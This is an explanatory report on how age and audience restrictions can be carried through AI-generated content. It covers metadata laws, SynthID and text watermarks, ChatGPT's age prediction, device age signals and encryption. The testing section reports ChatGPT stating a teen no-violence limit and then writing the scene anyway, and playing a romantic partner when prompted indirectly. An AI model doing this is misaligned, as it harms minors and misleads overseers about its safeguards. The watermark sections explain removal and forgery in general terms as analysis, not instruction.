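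California's Assembly Bill 853, as enacted in 2025, addresses metadata stripping more directly. From January 2027, its main requirements for large online platforms are to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes China's rules as the only nationwide ones that strictly require labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces.

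All of these marking and labelling rules concern origin only:

| Rule | Who has to act | What the mark or label discloses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, machine-readable marks | Providers of generative AI | That AI made or altered the content |
| AI Act, visible disclosure | People and companies that make deepfakes, except for personal use | That AI made or altered the content |
| Digital Services Act, with election guidelines | Very large platforms | That the content is generated or manipulated |
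| California's Assembly Bill 853 | Large online platforms | Where the content came from and how it was changed |

Laws on age signals deal with the recipient instead and don't depend on this metadata. The Californian law could still help preserve an audience rule, because a platform that complies by keeping the whole C2PA manifest will also keep a signed "minimum age: 18" in the file. But the law protects data about authenticity, origin and editing, so a platform could probably keep those parts and discard the age rule.

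## Can a watermark carry a restriction?

A watermark in a picture, video or recording can carry a short rule about who may receive it, and it survives cropping and compression much better than metadata does. However, the watermarks in wide use identify only the system that made the content. Rewriting a text also largely destroys its watermark. Even an intact watermark blocks nothing unless a program reads it and acts on it.

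### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for images, which uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder:

1. An image generator finishes a picture.
2. The encoder changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that depends on the picture and that people can't see.
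3. People crop, compress and share the picture.
4. The decoder examines a copy and calculates a score. If the score is above a set threshold, it reports a mark.
5. If the encoder also hid a message, the decoder can read it bit by bit.

The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt. DeepMind trains the networks on rotated, blurred or otherwise altered pictures, so the decoder learns to find the mark in changed copies, which a C2PA hash would no longer match.

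Detecting a watermark and reading a message hidden in it are separate tasks. A mark without a message indicates only that the picture probably came from a system that uses SynthID. A message of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so one bit can separate "adults only" from "everyone", and three bits could represent eight age ratings. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, can hide 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. A longer message makes the mark either easier to see or easier to damage. Gowal and colleagues discuss using the message to distinguish between AI models and between customer companies.

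### Who uses SynthID, and who can check for it?

On 6 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID detector to anyone who signs in. The detector can find watermarks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that support for Apple is coming soon. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, adopted SynthID in June, according to *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID* (Sood, 2026). However, Google's portal did not list ElevenLabs when the detector opened to the public.

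The portal reports whether it found a mark and, for video and audio, which segments contain one. It doesn't return an age rating or an account. If it finds nothing, another company's tool may have made the file, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Google limits how many files a person can check each day and bars automated bulk checks.

OpenAI has its own public checker that looks for SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata in images and audio. Developers can also use it through an API, so a social media platform could check uploads automatically, but only to find content from OpenAI's tools.

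### Three messages a mark could contain

A watermark could support an audience rule in at least three ways:

| Message | How a service would use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A flag, such as "adults only" | Compare it with the recipient's age | Nobody can update it in copies already released |
| A pointer to a policy on a server | Fetch the current rule, then compare it with the recipient | It depends on the server |
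| A code for the account that received the file | Look up the account if the file leaks | It identifies a person and blocks nothing |

A flag works for the horror story because the same age rule applies to everyone. It can't encode that Maya and Priya may see a salary chart but Tom may not. That rule would require a pointer to a list of permitted readers.

A pointer can take up much of a watermark's message. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Rijo. A unique pointer for each would need at least 37 bits, because 36 bits provide only about 69 billion values. If many files shared each policy, a 16-bit pointer could distinguish 65,536 policies.

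An account code is useful only after a leak. Suppose Maya gives Priya and two lawyers a salary chart, and the service marks each person's copy differently. If the chart appears on a public website, the code shows whose copy it came from. It doesn't prove that this person posted it, since someone else may have taken the copy from their computer. The service also has to mark the chart separately for each recipient, and people who compare their copies may find it easier to remove the marks.

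Leak tracing is already a commercial service. Gowal and colleagues cite Imatag, whose watermarking service seems to focus on tracking content and identifying leaks. Audience flags and policy pointers are still only possibilities for the large AI companies' marks, and neither Google's portal nor OpenAI's checker reports them.

### How many accounts can a code tell apart?

Suppose a service has one billion accounts and gives each its own 48-bit code. There are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, possible codes. If the decoder reads 48 random bits, perhaps because the picture has no mark, the chance that they match some account is:

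10⁹ / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000036

This is about 3.6 in a million, so a platform that tried to read codes from a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly connect about 3,600 of them to somebody's account. Checking for a mark first would reduce that to about four, if the check wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures and its errors were unrelated to the codes.

Editing an image can corrupt the message in its watermark. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, SynthID-O read 99.59% of message bits correctly after common edits of varying strength, and 98.07% after the same kinds of edit at their strongest. If errors were independent, the decoder would read all 48 bits correctly about 82% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second. In practice, errors probably cluster in the most damaged images, so the decoder would read some copies perfectly and rarely recover the full message from others.

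The service could accept codes with a few wrong bits, but this would greatly increase the number of false matches. If it allowed up to three wrong bits, each account would match 18,473 readings instead of one, and the chance that a random reading matches some account would rise from 3.6 in a million to about 6%.

Error correction is a better solution. In the simplest version, the service shortens the code to 45 bits, hides it three times in the 136 available bits and takes a majority vote on each bit. With 98.07% of bits correct, the chance of recovering the whole code rises from about 42% to 95%. But a shorter code raises the chance of a random match to about 28 in a million. More efficient codes involve the same trade-off, because bits used to repair errors can't also distinguish accounts. When the tests combined edits at full strength, only 89.46% of bits were correct, and the three copies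 would give the right code only about a quarter of the time.

An "adults only" flag is much easier to preserve because it needs only one bit. The service could repeat that bit throughout the message, and a majority vote would still recover it even if a tenth of the copies were wrong.

### The April 2026 proposal to trace every picture

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a user's identifier in every picture the user generates. The proposal is aimed at harmless pictures with harmful captions, such as an ordinary street scene posted with the words "I know your address". A classifier would examine the picture and caption together. If it classified the post as harmful, the system would read the identifier and investigators would try to find the user.

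The researchers tried several ways of hiding the identifier in 1,100 images, then compressed the images as heavily reduced JPEG files:

| Method | What it hides | Identifiers verified after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods that store exact bits | A full digital signature of 1,024 bits | 0% |
| Spread-spectrum, in wavelets | A 32-bit code | 77.4% |
| Spread-spectrum, in pixels | A 32-bit code | 96.8% |

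The full signature would be strong evidence because nobody could forge it without the private key. But the program can verify it only if every bit is right, and compression changed some bits in every image. Spread-spectrum methods store each bit across many pixels or wavelet coefficients (numbers that describe coarse and fine detail), which makes the bits much more durable but leaves room for fewer of them.

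A 32-bit code is too short to identify one person on a large service. Only about 4.3 billion such codes exist, so if a billion accounts received them at random, about one account in five would share its code with another. This problem did not arise in the experiment because the researchers compared each picture with the code they had put in it.

Guan and colleagues did not test the final step of identifying a person. They suggest that authorised investigators could compare usernames, activity patterns and third-party cookies, which can track people across websites. This would be a substantial loss of privacy. The system reads identifiers only from posts it classifies as harmful, but every picture contains one, so anybody with the decoder and the account records could trace a satirical picture that someone wants to share anonymously.

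The paper raises privacy as a problem with a different approach, in which image services log what each user creates. Its own system has the same problem, because it also needs a way to connect identifiers to people. Susser and colleagues warn that marks tied to individual accounts could be used for surveillance, and that this use might even be what drives companies to adopt watermarks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's text watermark for Claude does not encode the customer's identity, prompts or conversation data.

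Tracing would also help little with the horror story, because the code would identify the adult who made the pictures rather than the friend who posted the link. An age flag would be more useful and wouldn't need to identify anyone.

### Ordinary handling, removal and forgery

A watermark may survive whatever careless users do to it but not a deliberate attempt to remove it. Fábrega and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness to honest handling from robustness to an adversary, and treat resistance to forgery as a third property.

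SynthID-O watermarks survive ordinary handling very well. Gowal and colleagues tested them on 10,000 photographs with 30 common changes, including filters, rotation and compression. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, even at the strongest settings. The decoder found 99.98% of marks after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest changes, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. These are Google's own results for the partner version, and the public portal's documentation gives no accuracy rates. The results are plausible, though, because the marks Google and OpenAI can read generally survived the platform upload test.

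These rates do not predict what happens when someone chooses changes specifically to defeat the decoder. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to resist some attacks, but they report no success rates for removal or forgery. They say perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that a developer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's text watermark.

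Susser and colleagues also cite a theoretical limit. In 2024, Hanlin Zhang and others showed that, under fairly general assumptions, any watermark can be removed without noticeably damaging the content. Roughly, a picture has an enormous number of acceptable variations, and only a small share of them can count as marked, or the detector would flag ordinary pictures too. Someone who can keep changing the picture while preserving its quality will eventually reach an unmarked version. Removal may still be difficult for a typical 15-year-old, but the result means that better engineering can't make a mark permanent.

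A forger could hide a news photograph from teenagers by adding an "adults only" flag to its watermark, or frame someone for a leak by adding that person's account code. Susser and colleagues explain that most current AI watermarks use the same secret key to add and detect the mark, so anyone who obtains the detector can also forge marks. Researchers are working on schemes whose detectors can't be used to add marks, but theoretical results suggest that these are unlikely to be very robust.

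This is a problem for audience rules, which need many companies to read the same flag. Giving each company a detector would spread the secret key. A central checking service would keep the key private, but attackers could use it to test whether their changes had worked, which is a good reason to limit the number of checks.

A company can make forgery harder by storing a fingerprint of each picture it generates, a compact description that still matches after small changes. It would accept a mark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint. This would protect people from false accusations, but the company would have to keep a record of every picture. Gowal and colleagues note that the cost and the number of false matches grow with the database.

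### What happens when another agent rewrites the text?

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so an agent that rewords the text largely removes it. Adobe explains a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software splits the possible tokens into seemingly random green and red lists and makes the green ones more likely. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens.

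If the lists are equal in size, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The chance that it contains 130 or more is less than one in 10,000, so a count that high is good evidence of a mark.

According to Digital Trends, SynthID for text also adjusts the probability of each token, and its detector compares the resulting scores with the patterns expected in marked and unmarked text. Anthropic based Claude's watermark on this system, while OpenAI has developed its own, called textGrain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

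With a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

The green-list method helps explain why such a modest edit can do so much damage. If each green list depends on the token before it, changing one token also disrupts the evidence from the next. If edits change a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 56% (0.75²) are unchanged and still follow the same token as before. The 30 extra green tokens in the example would fall to about 17, barely enough for detection at a 1% false positive rate. OpenAI's method may differ in its details, but it also depends on a pattern in the words.

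Paraphrasing changes far more than a quarter of the words, and translation changes nearly all of them. When the agent summarises the horror story for the class, it uses its own words, so any "adults only" flag in the original wording is lost. Long passages that the agent copies exactly might keep their marks. If the agent's model has its own watermark, the summary will contain that mark, but it only identifies the model that wrote the summary. To preserve the restriction, software around the agent would have to read the flag before the agent starts and add it to the summary, much as information-flow control does with labels.

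Text also has much less room for a message than pictures do. Susser and colleagues consider a strong personal mark unrealistic for text because a writer has too few free choices. Code usually offers even fewer choices than a story. A sentence that gives a salary of 84,000 is an extreme case, because the model can't change the number and the few other words are not enough to hide a reliable message.

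Outsiders are also limited in how they can check for OpenAI's text mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to detection first. A school's agent therefore may not be able to check a story for a mark.

### Are weak marks still useful?

Susser and colleagues accept that a determined person can remove a mark, but argue that marks can still discourage some misuse by making it take more effort. Removing marks from many files is also harder than removing one. This is a reasonable defence for audience rules because many restrictions are lost by accident, as in the horror story. A flag in the story's pictures could well have survived being saved and posted in the group chat, where metadata might have disappeared.

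They also propose using watermarks to measure how much AI content there is on a whole platform, and compare this to testing wastewater for disease. Errors matter less here because the platform doesn't have to decide about any particular file. Suppose a text detector with OpenAI's reported rates flags 8.9% of the passages on a website. If nobody has edited them, about 10% of the passages are marked:

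(8.9% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 10%

But if people had changed a quarter of the words in every marked passage, the detector would find only 17% of those passages, and the same 8.9% would mean that about half of all passages were marked. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much people edit. A count of flagged pictures should be more reliable, since ordinary edits rarely destroy an image mark. A service for teenagers could use such a count to estimate how much adults-only material was reaching its users and whether a new filter had reduced it.

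Keeping a particular picture from the 15-year-old would take more than measuring the problem. The chat app would have to run a detector and check the flag against the user's age. Otherwise, it would show a marked picture just as it shows an unmarked one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that watermark checks depend on coordination between institutions that current arrangements do not provide. For instance, the app would need its own way to read the marks at scale, because Google's public portal bars automated bulk checks.

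## Can the recipient be checked where the content is shown?

The app or device that shows the content can check the recipient, even if every earlier system has dropped the restriction. It needs to know the relevant fact about the viewer, such as their age, and to recognise restricted content, and it often gets one of these wrong. ChatGPT left testers in its adult version after they had repeatedly said they were 13, and no classifier can tell from a salary figure alone who is allowed to read it.

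In the horror story, the group chat's app would be well placed to make this check. It would only need to have a record that one member is 15, detect the gore and hide it on that member's screen. This would work even though the pictures had lost their metadata and the friend who posted them knew nothing about the age rule.

### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT applies this set of protections and features to an account if the user gives an age from 13 to 17, or if OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18.

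The software that makes this estimate is called age prediction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of its signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds the general topics the user talks about. The estimate can change, so ChatGPT may move an account into teen mode after months of adult use. An adult can then get out as follows:

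1. ChatGPT turns on the teen protections and sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age.
2. The user gives Persona, an outside company, a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
3. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, and deletes the selfie or ID within seven days.
4. If the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the protections and stops predicting that account's age.

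In teen mode, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, dangerous challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It shows no ads and limits some features. Teenagers can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is harder to correct. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, ChatGPT gives about a week's notice before it moves an account out of teen mode. If it moves a 15-year-old by mistake, the link to the parent's account ends, and the parent can't verify the child's age for them. The account settings also hide the "Verify age" option once ChatGPT classifies the user as an adult. The parent can send a new invitation to link the accounts, but the teenager has to accept it, and one who prefers the adult version has little reason to.

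All of this depends on an account. When OpenAI announced teen mode, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well it could detect teenagers who were logged out. A system that relies on an account's history has very little information about them.

### How often is the estimate wrong?

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rates. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. The figure dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

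TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults, including paying subscribers, also end up in teen mode, but it gives no rate. Even a low rate would affect many people because most users are adults. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them under 18, and the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Teen mode would contain 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be there by mistake. OpenAI could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is under 18, but it would miss more teenagers.

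OpenAI wrote in January that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it isn't confident about someone's age. But OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, and that the protections added in the meantime are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

### What Common Sense Media's test found

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

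To test age prediction, the researchers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. None of the accounts moved into teen mode. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The chat model used the age of 13 in its answer, but the account setting that controls the protections did not change.

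OpenAI replied that it deliberately requires several signals. This is reasonable up to a point, since an adult might write "I'm 13" as a joke or while asking on a child's behalf. The test also lasted only one week, and OpenAI says a prediction can take two, so the accounts might have switched later. But a week is long enough for a 13-year-old to read a lot of adult material. ChatGPT could apply the teen rules to any conversation in which the user claims to be 13, while OpenAI gathers more evidence about the account.

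The researchers ran most of their prompts on accounts with a stated age under 18, where ChatGPT had no identification problem to solve. Some safeguards failed anyway:

| Safeguard on teen accounts | What the testers found after the launch |
|---|---|
| No sexual or romantic roleplay | ChatGPT refused direct requests, but played a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" |
| No first-person violent roleplay | ChatGPT sometimes stated the limit and then wrote the scene |
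| Help in a crisis | It named a hotline, a professional or another medical resource for 74% of the 201 prompts that called for one, compared with 77% before |
| Alerts to parents | Testers got none from more than a dozen new accounts, in conversations lasting up to an hour |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | A teenager could leave the mode by deleting "@study" from a message |

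The violent roleplay is the clearest failure of an audience-dependent restriction. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid it even when it isn't graphic, and ChatGPT wrote it anyway, though it had the information about which rules applied. In one case it said it would keep a shooting at a carnival non-graphic, then narrated a father's escape with his daughter. The researchers give no failure rate for these requests, so it is unclear how often a teenager would get such a scene.

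OpenAI disputed the results, saying that much of the parental alert testing was done before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay explains only some of the missing alerts. OpenAI also said that its own larger dataset showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to under-18s, and that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible.

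Any change to the underlying model between July and September would also affect the before-and-after comparison. The researchers did not test image generation or group chats, so the results don't show whether a teenager can get a gory picture. They found no meaningful difference between the answers given to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. ChatGPT for Teens therefore seems to distinguish only teenagers from adults, and a perfect age estimate would not give younger teenagers stricter protection.

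### What binds a vetted laboratory?

AI companies do the opposite with dangerous technical help, treating everyone as unvetted until an organisation shows that it qualifies. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

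Vetting should produce fewer mistakes than age prediction because it covers far fewer people, who have to apply and can provide documents. A mistaken refusal also burdens the applicant less, since they can still use Fable.

But the company vets an organisation, and the output is ordinary text. Suppose a biologist at an approved laboratory emails an answer from Mythos to a student elsewhere. The student's email program can't detect that the answer was restricted or that the student is unvetted. A contract and the laboratory's own rules can forbid the email, but Anthropic can withdraw access only after somebody notices the breach, as with the contract for the talking teddy bear. Claude's text watermark wouldn't help trace the leak, because it doesn't identify the customer.

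If the student pastes the answer into Fable and asks for help with the next step, Fable's safeguards may detect the subject and trigger a refusal. This check works without information about where the text came from. However, it can only prevent further help from Fable, and the student keeps the original answer.

### Age signals from phones and app stores

A chat app can't easily estimate the age of someone who has just installed it. Phones often have better information, because a parent may have entered the child's birth date when setting up the device. Apple's Declared Age Range interface, introduced in 2025, lets an app check whether its user is above or below certain ages, such as 13, 16 and 18. The app receives a range instead of a birth date, and families can decide whether to share the range.

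California is about to make a similar signal compulsory. Its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe how it works:

1. The operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account.
2. When a person downloads and launches an app, the app's developer has to request the signal.
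3. The operating system or app store returns one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

The last step matters because a developer can no longer avoid duties towards children by not asking about age. A second law, SB 1119, builds on this by requiring operators of companion chatbots to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Its definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

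The signal is only as accurate as the age someone enters at setup. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that ticking a box to confirm a user is over 18 is not good enough for chatbots. An age entered by a parent is better evidence than a box ticked by a teenager. But a teenager who sets up the device alone can enter a false age, and every app will then receive the same wrong information.

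The signal also misses several of the routes by which content reaches a teenager. LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) contains amendments to the law that the legislature passed on 27 August 2026. Both the original law and the amended text concern the device's primary user:

| How the 15-year-old opens the story | What the service showing it learns |
|---|---|
| In an app on their own phone | The bracket 13 to 15 |
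| In an app on a parent's phone | Usually 18 and over, because the parent is the primary user |
| On a website, through a browser | Nothing from the law's signal |
| Through an agent with a browser in the cloud | Nothing about the teenager, because the website sees only the agent's browser |

Eichen and Leong explain that SB 1119 requires another method for chatbots that people open in a browser. California's proposed regulations would accept facial analysis, government ID or a cryptographic proof, but not a user's own statement of age. In July, legislators also removed part of AB 1856. Alajaji (2026) argues in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* that this part would have made browsing the internet less private and secure.

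The agent's developer could fill some of the gap. If a teenager uses an agent through an app, the developer receives the teenager's age bracket and can check pages before the agent shows or summarises them. But the amended text defines the signal as something an application receives, so it gives the agent no way to pass the bracket on with a request. It would also forbid anyone to ask for the signal unless a law requires them to. This protects privacy but could prevent a website from adding a voluntary check.

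### Recognising the content on the device

An app that knows the viewer's age still needs to know that a picture is gory before it can restrict it. Platforms often rely on a flag set by the person who posts the content or by a moderator. The flag can still apply when the content is embedded in another website, as long as the original platform delivers it. YouTube, for instance, generally makes people open an age-restricted video on YouTube itself and sign in. If someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the new platform has to assess it again.

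A phone can also examine the content itself. Apple's Communication Safety, a feature for children's accounts, uses a classifier on the device to look for nudity in photos and videos, for example when a child receives one in Messages:

1. The sender's phone encrypts the picture and sends it.
2. The child's phone decrypts it and runs the classifier.
3. If the classifier detects nudity, the phone blurs the picture and shows a warning.

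The check still works if the picture has been screenshotted, cropped or stripped of its metadata. It also works in encrypted chats, where the messaging company can't see the picture, and Apple doesn't receive a copy. But Apple designed the feature to detect nudity, so gore would need another classifier. A teenager can also choose to view the picture after the warning.

Apple's public descriptions of the feature give no accuracy rate. Any check at delivery can fail because it has the wrong age or misses the content. OpenAI's check of finished pictures in standard mode caught 87.3% of forbidden pictures. A delivery check that did as well and recognised 88% of minors would stop about 77% of forbidden pictures from reaching minors (0.88 × 0.873), if the errors were independent. The two rates come from different systems, so this isn't a forecast for any real app, but it shows why a delivery check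 works better when a flag from the maker can supplement the classifier.

### Encryption that only some people can open

Encryption can enforce a rule without recognising the content. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the sender's app encrypts each message so that only the recipients' devices can decrypt it. If Maya, the finance chief, sends Priya the salary table this way, neither Tom nor the messaging company can read it. This works well when the rule names the people allowed to see the content, and it doesn't need an employer to manage usage rights.

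"Adults only" is a rule for a class of people, most of whom the sender has never met. Attribute-based encryption can handle this:

1. An authority checks people's attributes and gives each person a key that represents theirs, such as "adult" or "vetted biologist".
2. The sender encrypts the file under a rule, such as "adult and vetted biologist".
3. The recipient's key opens the file only if its attributes satisfy the rule. Two people can't combine their keys to qualify, in well-designed schemes.

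This method doesn't need to contact a server each time someone opens a file, unlike the sticky policies that release a key through a trust authority. But access is harder to revoke because the person already has a working key. The authority that issues the keys must also establish who is an adult first, just as ChatGPT must. An adult can lend a key to a teenager or, more simply, send them a screenshot of the picture.

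Encryption also prevents the companies that relay content from checking it for gore, so a service that encrypts everything must apply its age rules before encryption or on the recipient's device.

### Privacy, misjudged adults and content that classifiers miss

Checking every viewer means collecting information about all of them, including adults. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* openly places teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. Some users were unconvinced, including one quoted by TechRadar who wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies." TechRadar also reported that Persona returns only a yes or no, but OpenAI's help page says the company may receive the user's date of birth.

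Tsukayama (2026), in *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, objects to California's signal on grounds of privacy and free speech. The signal is less intrusive than an ID check, since an app receives one of four age brackets and no name, but many developers still learn which of their users are children. On-device detection is more private because the phone can use the child's age and examine the picture without sending either to anyone.

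When a service misjudges adults as minors, they lose access to lawful material. OpenAI says these adults keep their accounts and can verify their age. That is a fair remedy for people who have a camera and are willing to use it, but it helps much less if they have no accepted ID and Persona misjudges their age from a selfie. A service can reduce the harm by restricting only the material that requires it, so that a misjudged adult loses a gory illustration, for example, but keeps everything else.

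Better age checks would not help with content that no classifier recognises. To restrict a salary, the app would still need the set of people allowed to read it. A classifier may also miss a dangerous protocol that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. Even for age rules, a classifier trained on gore would flag a bloody dragon but miss a bloodless description of self-harm, which can be more dangerous to a 15-year-old.
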